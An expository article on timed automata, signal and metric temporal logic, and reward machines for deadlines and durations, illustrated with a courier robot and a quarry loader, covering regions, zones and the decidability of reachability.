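# Timed automata and signal temporal logic for deadlines and durations in agent tasks

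## What must a specification track to express deadlines, durations and thresholds?

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Many specifications constrain only the order of events, such as requiring that a request come before its answer or that the doors close before the lift moves. For machines that act in the physical world, order is often not enough. An airbag that opens one second after the crash opens in the right order but too late. Timed automata, metric temporal logic (MTL) and signal temporal logic (STL) are formal languages for stating when something must happen, how long it must last, and within which limits a measured quantity must stay. Engineers use them to check designs and compute controllers, and some researchers now use them to train learning agents.

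Koymans introduced MTL in 1990, according to *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2018). MTL attaches time intervals to the operators of temporal logic ("always", "eventually", "until"). Alur and Dill introduced timed automata, which are finite-state machines with stopwatches, in a preliminary paper the same year and published the full version, *A theory of timed automata*, in 1994. They had in mind devices that need correct timing, such as airplanes and toasters. Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check properties of continuous signals, such as a simulator's output.

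### A courier robot with four requirements

A courier robot has to carry one parcel across a building. Its task has four requirements:

1. Collect the parcel within 14 minutes of starting.
2. Then spend at least 3 unbroken minutes in a disinfecting bay.
3. Deliver the parcel within 10 minutes of collecting it.
4. Never let the battery fall below 20%.

The bounds are inclusive, so a delivery exactly 10 minutes after collection is on time. The requirements also constrain one another. If collection happens at the last permitted moment, the latest permitted delivery is at minute 24. The bay takes at least 3 of the 10 minutes between collection and delivery, which leaves at most 7 for driving, and for charging if the battery runs low.

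Could a robot learn this task from rewards? Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, usually models the environment as a Markov decision process. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. The courier's state might hold its position, its charge and whether the parcel is on board; its actions are to move, pick up, put down or stand still. "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the odds of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

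Discounting rewards earlier delivery but does not express a deadline. With one step per second, γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1 for delivery, a delivery 9 minutes after collection is worth about 0.58 at the moment of collection, and one after 11 minutes is worth about 0.52. The value declines gradually, with no sharp drop at the tenth minute. An agent that could earn slightly more than this difference by doing something else first would therefore get a higher return by delivering late.

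### What an untimed reward machine can require

This set-up has another gap, because the reward depends only on the current transition and the state as described does not record whether the robot has been to the bay.

A finite automaton can keep that record. It has finitely many states, including one start state, and reads a word (a sequence of symbols) one symbol at a time. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The automaton accepts a finite word if it ends in an accepting state. For a run that never ends, one of Alur and Dill's rules is that some accepting state must recur infinitely often.

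For the courier, let the symbols be *collect*, *enter*, *leave* and *deliver*. The automaton starts in a state "seeking" and moves to "carrying" on *collect*, to "in bay" on *enter*, to "disinfected" on *leave* and to the accepting state "done" on *deliver*. A *deliver* in any state before "disinfected" leads to "failed", which the automaton cannot leave. The automaton thus requires the courier to collect before delivering and to visit the bay in between.

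A reward machine is a finite automaton of this kind that also sets the agent's reward. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, a labelling function gives the set of propositions that are true at each step in the environment. The machine takes this set as input, changes state and outputs a reward function or, in a simple reward machine, a number. In their example, an agent in an office must fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without stepping on the decorations. The machine moves to a second state when the agent gets the coffee and, from that state, gives a reward of 1 when the agent delivers it. If the agent breaks a decoration, the episode ends with no reward. The courier's machine has the same structure.

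The agent then chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state. The reward is again Markovian over these pairs of states, so standard learning algorithms apply. *FORM* (2025), a paper on reward machines that use first-order logic, treats the machine's state as the agent's external memory.

Suppose that in two runs the robot collects the parcel, enters the bay, leaves it and delivers, but the delivery comes 9 minutes after collection in one run and 11 in the other. A machine that moves only on events reads the same word both times, *collect enter leave deliver*, so it ends in the same state and gives the same reward. No arrangement of states can change this, because a deterministic automaton has at most one run on any given word. Likewise, a ten-second visit to the bay and a three-minute visit both produce the word *enter leave*.

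Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) go further in *About Time*, adding clocks to reward machines because they consider ordinary ones unable to express timing constraints. That is fair for machines that react only to events, but too strong as a general claim. The reward machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues gets an input at every step, even if it is only the empty set because nothing of note is true. If every step takes the same time, the machine can measure time by counting these inputs.

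### Counting ticks, and what it costs

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can separate only histories that differ on some finite set of regular expressions, so it cannot keep a count with no upper bound. Checking a deadline requires counting only up to the limit. For a limit of 14 minutes, the automaton needs a state for each tick up to 14 minutes and one more for "beyond the limit", since all later times are treated the same. Roy and colleagues similarly cap their clocks, because increasing a clock past the largest constant in any comparison changes no outcome.

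With one-second ticks, the 14-minute limit is 840 ticks, so its counter needs 842 values (0 to 840, plus "beyond the limit"). When the robot collects the parcel, the same counter can reset to zero and track the 10-minute deadline. The time in the bay needs a second counter because it runs at the same time as the first. This counter needs 182 values (0 to 180, plus "beyond the limit"). Together the counters have 842 × 182 = 153,244 combinations of values, whereas the task had half a dozen states when only order mattered.

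Some of these combinations never occur (the bay counter can stay at zero until the robot has the parcel), so a careful designer would need fewer states, but removing them does not change how the number grows. A tick of a tenth of a second gives 8,402 × 1,802, or about 15 million states. Making the tick ten times finer multiplies the number of states by close to a hundred with two counters and close to a thousand with three. Adding a separate counter for the 10-minute deadline, even at one-second ticks, raises the count to about 92 million.

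Counters also multiply the number of states a learning agent has to explore. Tabular Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning, stores an estimate of future reward for every pair of state and action, and its guarantee of reaching an optimal policy assumes that the agent tries every pair repeatedly. On a floor of 400 cells, the courier would face about 61 million combinations of position and counter values, not counting the battery. The problem is worse if the machine has to be learned from examples instead of written by a designer. *FORM* reports that learning a reward machine quickly becomes infeasible as its number of states grows.

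Alur and Dill describe two ways to turn time into ticks, and both lose accuracy. In the discrete-time model, every event happens at a whole number of time units, and silent symbols fill the gaps, so an event's position in the word is also its time. This suits some digital circuits, whose signals change in step with a common clock. In what they call the fictitious-clock model, events happen at any real-valued time, but the record holds only the readings of a digital clock, as *tick* symbols between the events.

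Suppose the courier robot's digital clock shows whole minutes. The robot collects at 3 min 54 s and delivers at 13 min 6 s. The clock reads 3 and then 13, a difference of ten ticks, but the true gap is 9 min 12 s. On another day the robot collects at 3 min 6 s and delivers at 13 min 54 s, a true gap of 10 min 48 s. The two records are identical, although only the first delivery was on time. A one-second tick reduces the error to less than a second but doesn't remove it. The designer has to choose the tick in advance, and a finer tick requires more states.

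### Timed words and signals

The alternative is to record the times themselves. Time is discrete if its moments are whole numbers of some unit, and dense if there is always another moment between any two, as with the real numbers. In *Timed Temporal Logics*, Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017) find that the literature is clearly split between the two. Alur and Dill preferred dense time as the more natural model of physical processes. However, there is no obvious way to turn dense-time records into ordinary words, so the standard theory of automata does not automatically carry over.

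A timed word is a sequence of events, each with the time at which it occurs. One run of the courier, in minutes, is

(*start*, 0) (*collect*, 12.5) (*enter*, 14) (*leave*, 17.5) (*deliver*, 21.5).

Subtracting the times gives 9 minutes from collection to delivery and 3.5 minutes in the bay. If the last time were 23.5 instead, the delivery would come 11 minutes after collection. The events would be in the same order, but the timed word would be different, and an automaton that compares times could now reject it.

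Ho and colleagues and Alur and Dill both require the times in a timed word to strictly increase, though both papers note that their results still hold if several events share a time. Ho and colleagues also start the sequence at time 0. In an infinite timed word, the times must also grow past every bound. This excludes Zeno words, such as one with events at 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on, which has infinitely many events before time 2. Without this condition, a robot could take infinitely many actions without ever reaching its deadline.

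A signal is a function that gives the value of one or more quantities at every moment, including the moments between events, which a timed word does not describe. The battery charge b(t) is a signal, and so is the statement "the robot is in the bay", which is true or false at each t. Theorists usually require that a signal with a finite set of values change only finitely often in any finite stretch of time, a property called finite variability.

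These two kinds of record lead to two ways of reading a formula. Pointwise semantics evaluates it only at the moments when an event or observation occurs, while continuous semantics evaluates it at every moment of real time. The same run can satisfy a formula under one reading and violate it under the other.

In an example from Bouyer and colleagues, a system is in state *a* from time 0 and moves to state *c* at time 3.2. Suppose *a* means "in the corridor", *c* means "at the pick-up point", and time is in minutes. The requirement is that the robot stay out of the corridor until it reaches the pick-up point. Their definition of "until" covers the moments strictly between now and the arrival. Under continuous semantics the requirement fails, because the robot is in the corridor at all of those moments. Under pointwise semantics the requirement holds, even though the robot spent the whole 3.2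 minutes in the corridor, because there are no observations between 0 and 3.2 to test.

A formula can also hold under continuous semantics but fail under pointwise semantics. One example is "at some moment in the next 2 minutes, it will be true that the robot later reaches the pick-up point". Under continuous semantics the formula holds, because at minute 1 it is true that the robot later reaches the pick-up point. Pointwise it fails, because the only later observation comes at minute 3.2, after the 2 minutes are over. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic* (2017) gives a more extreme disagreement, using a formula that requires a contradiction to be true exactly one time unit from now. Pointwise, any timed word with no event at exactly that distance satisfies the formula, while under continuous semantics nothing can.

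Cases like these favour the continuous reading, and Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017) cite the argument that signals are the most suitable model for real-time systems. They also note that existing tools such as Uppaal, a widely used program for checking timed automata, work on timed words. The pointwise reading is reasonable when the basic statements are about instantaneous events, such as *collect* and *deliver*. Ho and colleagues recover it from the continuous reading by marking every moment without an event with a "silent" symbol, then restricting the formula to the moments that lack the symbol.

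The choice matters most for the courier's battery. Suppose the charge drops to 18% at minute 13 and the robot recharges at a wall socket before it enters the bay at minute 14. If the charge is recorded only at the five events of the timed word, every reading can be above 20%, and requirement 4 passes.

### Deadlines, dwell times and thresholds

A deadline is an upper limit on the time between two events. Requirements 1 and 3 are deadlines, and each needs one running number. Requirement 1 needs the time since the start, and requirement 3 needs the time since collection. A deadline can fail without any event occurring. If the robot is stuck in a lift with the parcel on board, requirement 3 fails as soon as more than 10 minutes have passed since collection. A program that checks only when an event occurs would report the failure late, or never if the parcel is never delivered.

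A dwell time is how long a condition holds without interruption, and requirement 2 sets a lower limit on it. One running number is again enough, but it must reset to zero whenever the condition stops holding. Two separate 2-minute visits to the bay do not meet the requirement, even though they total 4 minutes.

Requirement 4 is a threshold, a comparison between a measured quantity and a constant, so it needs no timer. A labelling function can make the proposition "low" true whenever the charge is under 20%, and even an untimed reward machine can move to "failed" when "low" is true. But this loses the margin, since a charge of 21% and a charge of 80% get the same label. The margin could help an engineer compare two routes, or an agent learn to drive them. STL keeps it by building its formulas on the inequality b(t) ≥ 20.

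Real requirements often combine thresholds, deadlines and durations. Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal x that must settle down after a disturbance. Its absolute value must always be below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The numbers 6 and 1 are thresholds, 600 is a deadline and 300 is a dwell time, which starts only when |x| drops below 1. Suppose |x| drops below 1 at time 100 after the trigger, rises above 1 at 200 and drops below 1 again at 590. The first drop is too short, but the second can still meet the settling requirement if |x| stays below 1 until time 890, so the outcome can remain undecided until then.

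## How does a timed automaton express a deadline or a dwell time?

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with a fixed number of clocks, each of which measures the time since its last reset, so the automaton doesn't have to count ticks. Five locations and two clocks are enough for the courier's first three requirements, whereas counting seconds took 153,244 combinations of counter values.

### Locations, clocks and runs

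Bengtsson and Yi, in *Timed Automata*, define a timed automaton by these parts:

- a finite set of locations, including one start location
- a finite set of symbols (or actions)
- a finite set of clocks, which all read 0 at the start
- a finite set of edges, each with a source location, a guard, a symbol, a set of clocks to reset and a target location
- an invariant for each location, which is a condition on the clocks that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there.

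A location in a timed automaton corresponds to a state in an ordinary finite automaton. The separate term is useful because the full state of a timed automaton is a pair (ℓ, v), where ℓ is the location and v gives the value of every clock.

A guard is a conjunction of comparisons such as x ≤ 14 and y ≥ 3. Bengtsson and Yi use whole numbers as constants and also allow a guard to compare a difference x − y with a constant. Alur and Dill allow fractions, but this makes no essential difference because a limit of 2.5 minutes can be written as 5 half-minutes.

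The automaton can make two kinds of move. In a delay of length d, it stays in ℓ and every clock increases by d, so (ℓ, v) becomes (ℓ, v + d). The invariant of ℓ must hold throughout the delay. In a transition, the automaton follows an edge, which takes no time. The edge's guard must hold for v. The transition sets the clocks in the reset set to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, and the new clock values must satisfy the invariant of the target location.

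A run starts with all clocks at 0 and alternates delays with transitions. It reads a timed word if its transitions read the word's symbols in order, each at its given time. For finite words, the designer marks some locations as accepting, and the automaton accepts a word if at least one run that reads it ends in an accepting location.

### The courier's automaton and two runs

Clock x measures the time since the start until collection resets it. Clock y resets when the robot enters the bay. The only accepting location is "done", and there are no invariants yet.

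| From | Symbol | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeking | *collect* | x ≤ 14 | x | carrying |
| carrying | *enter* | none | y | in bay |
| in bay | *leave* | y ≥ 3 | none | disinfected |
| in bay | *leave* | y < 3 | none | carrying |
| disinfected | *deliver* | x ≤ 10 | none | done |

The fourth row is there because requirement 2 asks for one unbroken stay of 3 minutes and does not rule out a shorter visit before it. After a short visit the robot is back in "carrying" and can try again. (A designer who wants to permit trips through the bay before collection or after disinfection would add loops for them.)

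As with the tick counters, x can time both deadlines in turn, but the stay in the bay needs its own clock. Alur and Dill give a similar example in which events *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* occur in that order, *c* must come within 1 time unit of *a*, and *d* must come more than 2 time units after *b*. Each constraint alone needs one clock, but the intervals overlap, so together they need two. Alur and Dill also point out that several older models, such as timed Petri nets, put time bounds only on single transitions. The courier's 10-minute limit covers at least three transitions, and the automaton needs no separate limit for any of them.

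In two timed words, the robot collects at minute 11.5, enters the bay at 13.0 and delivers at 20.9. It leaves the bay at 16.2 in the first word and at 15.8 in the second.

| Word | Time | Event | x and y before | Guard | x and y after | Location after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | (start) | | | 0 and 0 | seeking |
| both | 11.5 | *collect* | 11.5 and 11.5 | x ≤ 14 holds | 0 and 11.5 | carrying |
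| both | 13.0 | *enter* | 1.5 and 13.0 | none | 1.5 and 0 | in bay |
| first | 16.2 | *leave* | 4.7 and 3.2 | y ≥ 3 holds | 4.7 and 3.2 | disinfected |
| first | 20.9 | *deliver* | 9.4 and 7.9 | x ≤ 10 holds | 9.4 and 7.9 | done (accepted) |
| second | 15.8 | *leave* | 4.3 and 2.8 | y < 3 holds | 4.3 and 2.8 | carrying |
| second | 20.9 | *deliver* | 9.4 and 7.9 | no edge | | rejected |

The second robot is on time but has not finished disinfecting, so it is still in "carrying", which has no edge for *deliver*. The guard for a minimum dwell time has to be on the edge that ends the dwell. At delivery, the clocks have the same values in both runs. If the designer had put y ≥ 3 on the *deliver* edge instead of the *leave* edge, the automaton would have accepted both words, because by then y measures the time since entry, including the drive.

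### Guards and invariants

The guard x ≤ 14 allows the robot to collect the parcel up to minute 14 but doesn't force it to, so a run can wait in "seeking" forever. Alur and Dill exclude such runs through acceptance, since a run that never leaves "seeking" never reaches an accepting location.

Invariants are a more direct way to force a move. Bengtsson and Yi trace them to a variant called timed safety automata, and the main tools use them. If the location "seeking" has the invariant x ≤ 14, a run must take some edge by minute 14. Bengtsson and Yi, like the tools, restrict invariants to upper bounds (x ≤ n or x < n), so a minimum duration goes into a guard, while a maximum can go into a guard or an invariant. If a location has the invariant y ≤ 5 and the exit guard y ≥ 3, and y resets on entry, a run stays there for between 3 and 5 minutes.

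A designer can move each upper bound in an invariant into the guards of the edges that enter and leave the location without changing which words the automaton accepts, so *On the Distance between Timed Automata* (2019) treats invariants as only notation. But invariants matter when an engineer wants to know everything a system might do, as is often the case, because guards alone would let the system wait in the location forever.

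Invariants can also leave a run unable to continue. Suppose "in bay" has the invariant x ≤ 10 and its only exit has the guard y ≥ 3. A robot that enters when x = 8 and y = 0 gets stuck 2 minutes later, because it can't stay once x reaches 10 and can't leave while y is only 2. A real robot would just be late, but in the automaton time cannot continue, so an engineer should first suspect an error in the model.

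### Deterministic and nondeterministic automata

A timed automaton can have several edges for the same symbol from one location and still be deterministic, as long as no two of their guards can hold at once. The courier's two *leave* edges meet this condition because one requires y to be below 3 and the other requires it to be at least 3. If the automaton also has a single start location, each timed word has at most one run.

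A nondeterministic automaton may have many runs on a word, and it accepts the word if any run accepts. Suppose a security team wants to know whether a door ever opened twice exactly 3 minutes apart. A nondeterministic automaton can check this with one clock. It can reset the clock at any one opening, and it accepts if the door opens when the clock reads 3, regardless of what happens in between. If such a pair of openings exists, some run resets the clock at the first of the two. A deterministic automaton cannot choose which opening to time, so it would have to keep the time of every opening in the last 3 minutes. No fixed number of clocks is enough for this, because the door could open any number of times in that period.

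Unlike ordinary finite automata, timed automata cannot always be made deterministic. Bengtsson and Yi attribute this to the freedom to reset any clock on any edge. If all edges with the same symbol reset the same clocks, an equivalent deterministic automaton exists. The courier's automaton meets this condition because *collect* always resets x, *enter* always resets y, and the other two symbols reset nothing.

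### Modelling the robot and monitoring it

The courier's automaton is a monitor that checks whether what the robot did meets the requirements. A timed automaton can also model what the robot is able to do, using time bounds measured from the robot. If the drive to the parcel takes between 9 and 13 minutes, the model has a location "driving" with the invariant x ≤ 13 and the exit guard x ≥ 9. The 14-minute deadline, by contrast, comes from the customer. A modeller who writes the invariant x ≤ 14 into the robot's model has assumed that the robot is never late, so checking requirement 1 on that model can't show whether the real robot meets the deadline.

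Determinism is convenient for a monitor because the program then has a single run to follow. The monitor should also have an edge for every event at every moment. The courier's automaton therefore needs another location, "failed", with edges leading to it for every case missing from the table, such as *collect* when x > 14 or *deliver* from "carrying". The program should also check x between events so that it reports a missed deadline immediately.

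To check a model against a monitor, engineers combine the two into a network. All clocks in the network advance together. The automata can take some edges on their own and others only jointly, by a handshake. In Uppaal, for example, an edge marked *leave!* in one automaton happens together with an edge marked *leave?* in another. The network's product automaton has a location for each combination of the components' locations and keeps all their clocks. For a joint edge, both guards must hold and both sets of resets apply. Building the product is mechanical but computationally demanding, according to Bengtsson and Yi, so Uppaal builds it piece by piece during the search. Alur and Dill's version of the check determines whether a deterministic specification automaton accepts every timed word that the product of the system's automata can produce.

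With handshakes, leaving out "failed" is a serious mistake. If the monitor has no edge for an early exit from the bay, the robot's *leave!* cannot synchronize at that moment, so the product contains no early exits. The check then passes even if the real robot leaves early every time.

### Infinitely many steps in finite time

Times in an infinite word must grow past every bound, but an automaton can still have runs that break this rule, and the courier's does. Suppose the robot enters the bay 1 minute after collection, stays for half a minute, leaves for a quarter of a minute, returns for an eighth, and so on. Every step obeys the guards, because each visit is shorter than 3 minutes and leads back to "carrying". The delays after the first minute add up to 1 minute, so x never reaches 2. In this run, the robot takes infinitely many steps but never delivers the parcel or misses the deadline.

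*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) calls an infinite run time-divergent if its delays add up to infinity. An analysis can ignore all other runs, or the modeller can rule them out by giving each loop a minimum duration. If every visit to the bay must last at least 6 seconds, at most 100 visits fit into 10 minutes.

Events can also get closer and closer together in a time-divergent run. Alur and Dill construct an automaton in which *a* happens at every whole time unit and the gap from each *a* to the next *b* keeps shrinking, for example from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. If all times had to be multiples of a fixed tick, however small, the gap could not shrink forever and the automaton would accept nothing, so no choice of tick can reproduce it.

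### A quarry vehicle as a network of timed automata

*TAMAA* (Gu, Enoiu and Seceleanu, 2020) uses such a network to plan missions for an autonomous wheel loader made by Volvo Construction Equipment. The loader digs at a stone pile, carries the stones to a crusher, takes the crushed stones to a second crusher, and drives to a charging point when its battery is low.

Their model has three kinds of automata:

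- The movement automaton has a location for each stopping place and each trip. A separate path-planning algorithm computes the travel time T around fixed obstacles. The trip's location has the invariant x ≤ T and the exit guard x ≥ T, so the trip takes exactly T.
- The task automaton has an idle location and one location per task. A task with shortest duration B and longest duration W has the invariant x ≤ W and the exit guard x ≥ B. The two automata synchronise on *move*, which is available only from the idle location, so the loader cannot drive while it digs.
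- The battery monitor uses a clock. At a first limit it signals that the battery is low, and at a second it enters a location in which the whole network gets stuck, because the loader has no power left.

Uppaal then handles two kinds of query. For the first, it searches for a run that finishes all tasks and empties the stone pile within N time units. If such a run exists, Uppaal returns it as the mission plan. For the second, it checks whether a condition holds in every reachable state, for instance that no task starts before the task it depends on has finished.

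For one loader with four tasks, including charging, Uppaal found a plan in half a second after exploring 113,719 states. The first kind of query took 0.2 seconds with 30 places and 30 tasks, and 14 seconds with 100 of each. Gu and colleagues call this growth in the number of states exponential, but their figures look closer to cubic. Going from 30 to 60 places and tasks multiplied the states by 7.7, and cubic growth would have multiplied them by 8. Adding loaders increased the time much more. With three places and three tasks, three loaders took 2 seconds, four took 5.6 hours, and five exhausted the computer's 16 GB of memory. Each new loader adds clocks and possible orders of events.

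The first query shows only that a successful run exists if the planner can choose how long each task takes, anywhere between B and W. Gu, Baranov and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis and Verification of Mission Plans for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, make this assumption explicit in a later version for quarry trucks, where loading takes 5 to 10 minutes and unloading 8 to 14. A plan that assumes loading takes 6 minutes can miss its deadline if loading takes 10. Guaranteeing the deadline whatever the durations turn out to be requires treating the environment as an opponent in a timed game.

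Halder and colleagues applied Uppaal to robot software at a lower level, according to *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025). They modelled the message channels of ROS, a widely used framework for robot programs, to find overflowing queues and interruptions by higher-priority senders.

### What clocks cannot record

The battery monitor in the quarry works only because Gu and colleagues assume that charge falls at a constant rate. A clock always grows at rate 1, so it cannot track the charge of a battery that drains faster on a slope or with a full load. The courier's automaton therefore covers only three of the four requirements.

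Clocks also cannot store a duration for later comparison. Alur and Dill show that no timed automaton accepts exactly the sequences of pairs *a*, *b* in which the gap between *a* and *b* is longer in each pair than in the one before. For the same reason, no timed automaton can require each of the courier's stays in the bay to be longer than the last if the number of stays is unlimited.

A clock also cannot pause. Once reset, it runs until its next reset, although Alur and Dill compare their clocks to stopwatches that start independently. Suppose the hospital that owns the courier relaxes requirement 2 and asks for a total of 3 minutes in the bay, over any number of visits. The robot stays for 2 minutes, leaves for 1 and returns for another 2, which makes 4 in total. At the end, a clock reset at the first entry reads 5, one reset at the first exit reads 3, and one reset at the second entry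 reads 2. The total is therefore 5 − 3 + 2, and more visits would need more clocks. But guards cannot add clocks in this way, and Alur and Dill show that allowing it makes basic questions about the automaton undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

A stopwatch, which pauses when the robot leaves the bay and resumes when it returns, would give the right total, but adding stopwatches also makes these questions undecidable in general. A tick counter can easily get this total by skipping the ticks while the robot is outside.

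## Which questions about timed automata can a computer decide, and how?

The basic question about a timed automaton is reachability, or whether some run reaches a given location. For example, if a model of the robot combined with a monitor can reach "failed", the design has a fault. A program can decide reachability for an ordinary finite automaton by searching its states, but a timed automaton has infinitely many states because its clocks take real values. Alur and Dill proved that an algorithm can still decide reachability for every timed automaton, because the clock values fall into finitely many groups, and values in the same group satisfy the same guards.

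### Regions

Call these groups regions, and let c_x be the largest constant that any guard compares with clock x. For the courier, c_x = 14 and c_y = 3. Two readings of the clocks belong to the same region if they agree on three things:

- the whole-number part of each clock, with all values above the clock's largest constant counting as the same
- which clocks read exactly a whole number
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts.

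Clocks above their largest constants don't matter for the last two conditions.

The whole-number part of each clock's value is usually enough to determine whether a guard holds. Exact whole numbers must be treated separately because 10 and 10.4 have the same whole-number part, but only x = 10 satisfies the guard x ≤ 10. All values of x above 14, such as 15 and 200, satisfy the same guards.

The order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. Suppose robot A is in the bay with x = 9.3 and y = 2.8, and robot B is there with the same whole-number parts but x = 9.9 and y = 2.2. Robot A completes its 3 minutes when x = 9.5, so it has half a minute left to deliver. Robot B completes its 3 minutes when x = 10.7, after the deadline.

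Alur and Dill show that an automaton with a set X of clocks has at most

|X|! · 2^|X| · Π(2c_x + 2)

regions, where the product runs over all the clocks. The factor 2c_x + 2 counts the c_x + 1 whole numbers from 0 to c_x, the c_x gaps between them, and everything above c_x. The other factors allow for every order of the fractional parts, including ties. For the courier the bound is 2 · 4 · 30 · 8 = 1,920.

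The actual number of regions is smaller. Two clocks give (2c_x + 2)(2c_y + 2) combinations of points and intervals. The order of the fractional parts matters only when both clocks are strictly between whole numbers and below their constants. Each of these c_x · c_y combinations splits into three regions, which adds two to the count. The courier therefore has 240 + 2 · 14 · 3 = 324 regions. For constants 2 and 1, the same formula gives the 28 regions that Alur and Dill draw, while their bound gives 192.

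Counting one-second ticks took 153,244 combinations, and finer ticks take more. The 324 regions cover every real-valued time without rounding, but their number depends on the constants. If the customer changes the first limit from 14 minutes to 14 minutes and 1 second, the designer has to express all limits in seconds. The constants become 841 and 180, and the number of regions rises to 912,368, which is more than the number of combinations with one-second ticks.

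### Searching the region automaton

Each state of Alur and Dill's region automaton pairs a location with a region. To find the possible next states, a program goes through the later regions in the order that time reaches them and tests the guards on the location's edges in each one. It needs to test each guard only once per region because all clock values in a region satisfy the same guards.

Robot A starts in the region where x is between 9 and 10, y is between 2 and 3, and y has the larger fractional part, so y reaches 3 while x is still below 10. The edge to "disinfected" then opens, and from there the edge to "done" stays open until x passes 10. In robot B's region, x reaches 10 first, so no path leads from it to "done". Every path in the region automaton corresponds to at least one real run, and the program can work out suitable delays for it.

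Infinite runs need an extra condition. As the previous section showed, the courier can enter and leave the bay faster and faster, and the region automaton represents this run as an ordinary loop. Alur and Dill exclude such loops by requiring every clock to read 0, or to exceed its largest constant, infinitely often. The courier's loop fails this condition because x stays between 1 and 2 forever.

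### Why reachability is PSPACE-complete

A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. It is PSPACE-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

Alur and Dill proved that reachability is PSPACE-complete. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks and with the number of digits in the constants, so storing the whole region automaton would take too much memory. But one region takes little memory to store, since it is described by an interval for each clock and the order of the fractional parts. A procedure that keeps only the current state and chooses each next state nondeterministically therefore needs only polynomial memory. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic procedure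 can do the same, also in polynomial memory.

To show that the problem is this hard, Alur and Dill use clocks as memory. They take a Turing machine whose tape has n cells and build a timed automaton that simulates it and has an accepting run exactly if the machine halts. To store symbol number i in a cell, the automaton resets one of the cell's clocks i time units after a marker event. The clock's later reading identifies the symbol. Each cell has two clocks, so the automaton can read the old symbol from one while it stores the new symbol in the other. With one more clock for the markers, 2n + 1 clocks are enough.

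Switching from dense to discrete time does not make the problem easier in the worst case. Alur and Dill note that the same proof works if all events happen at whole-number times.

### Zones and difference-bound matrices

Regions show what is decidable, but *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022) explains that there are too many of them for practical use. Tools such as Uppaal use zones instead. A zone is a set of clock values defined by bounds on clocks and on differences between clocks, such as 3 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ 10, and one zone can cover a great many regions.

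Programs store a zone as a difference-bound matrix. It has a row and a column for each clock and for the constant 0, and each entry is an upper bound on the row's value minus the column's value. The lower bound y ≥ 3 becomes 0 − y ≤ −3. (The matrix also records whether each bound is strict.)

Suppose the courier is leaving the bay, has completed its 3 minutes and is not yet late. Then y ≥ 3 and x ≤ 10. Also y ≤ x, because the robot collected the parcel before it entered. These bounds imply others, and a program makes all of them explicit:

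| Row minus column is at most | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 (was 0) | −3 |
| x | 10 | 0 | 7 (was ∞) |
| y | 10 (was ∞) | 0 | 0 |

The new bound x − y ≤ 7 comes from adding x − 0 ≤ 10 and 0 − y ≤ −3. The difference x − y does not change while both clocks run, and y was 0 when the robot entered the bay, so x − y is the time from collection to entry. The robot must therefore enter the bay within 7 minutes of collecting the parcel, although none of the automaton's guards contains the number 7.

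Tightening a matrix is a shortest-path problem. If 0, x and y are places, each entry is the length of a one-way road from its row to its column. The direct road from x to y had infinite length, but the route through 0 has length 10 − 3 = 7. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds all the shortest routes in time proportional to the cube of the number of clocks. A round trip of negative length means that the zone is empty. For example, if the robot entered the bay 8 minutes or more after collection, then y − x ≤ −8, and the round trip from x through 0 and y back to x has length 10 − 3 − 8 = −1, so no clock values satisfy all three bounds.

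The other operations are faster, and each takes time proportional to the number of clocks. To let time pass, a program deletes the upper bounds on single clocks and keeps the bounds on differences. To reset y, it copies the row and column of 0 into those of y.

A search of the courier's automaton produces only six zones, shown here after any delay in the location:

| Location | How the run got there | Zone |
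|---|---|---|
| seeking | start | x = y |
| carrying | *collect* | x ≤ y ≤ x + 14 |
| in bay | *enter* | y ≤ x |
| carrying | *leave* after a short visit | y ≤ x |
| disinfected | *leave* after 3 minutes or more | 3 ≤ y ≤ x |
| done | *deliver* | y ≥ 3 and y ≤ x ≤ y + 7 |

If the robot returns to the bay after a short visit, the search reaches a zone it already has for "in bay", so it stops there. The 7-minute limit on entering the bay appears again in the last row.

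### Making the search stop

This search ended by itself, but others do not. Suppose the robot also checks a door exactly once a minute while it is in "seeking". This adds an edge from "seeking" back to itself, with the guard y = 1 and a reset of y. After k checks the zone is x − y = k. The zones for different k do not contain one another, so the search never ends.

To make the search end, tools extrapolate, enlarging each zone by relaxing any bound beyond the largest constants. From the fifteenth check onwards, the courier's zone becomes x − y > 14, and the search ends because the sixteenth check adds nothing. The enlarged zone contains values that no run reaches, such as x − y = 15.5. If every guard compares a single clock with a constant, these extra values never make a new location reachable.

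This method can fail when a guard compares the difference between two clocks with a constant. Bengtsson and Yi's definition allows such guards, called diagonal constraints, and the main tools accepted them. In *Timed Automata May Cause Some Troubles* (2002), Bouyer describes finding that published correctness proofs for the algorithm in Uppaal and another tool, Kronos, were incomplete. She tried to write a complete proof but found a counterexample to the algorithm's correctness.

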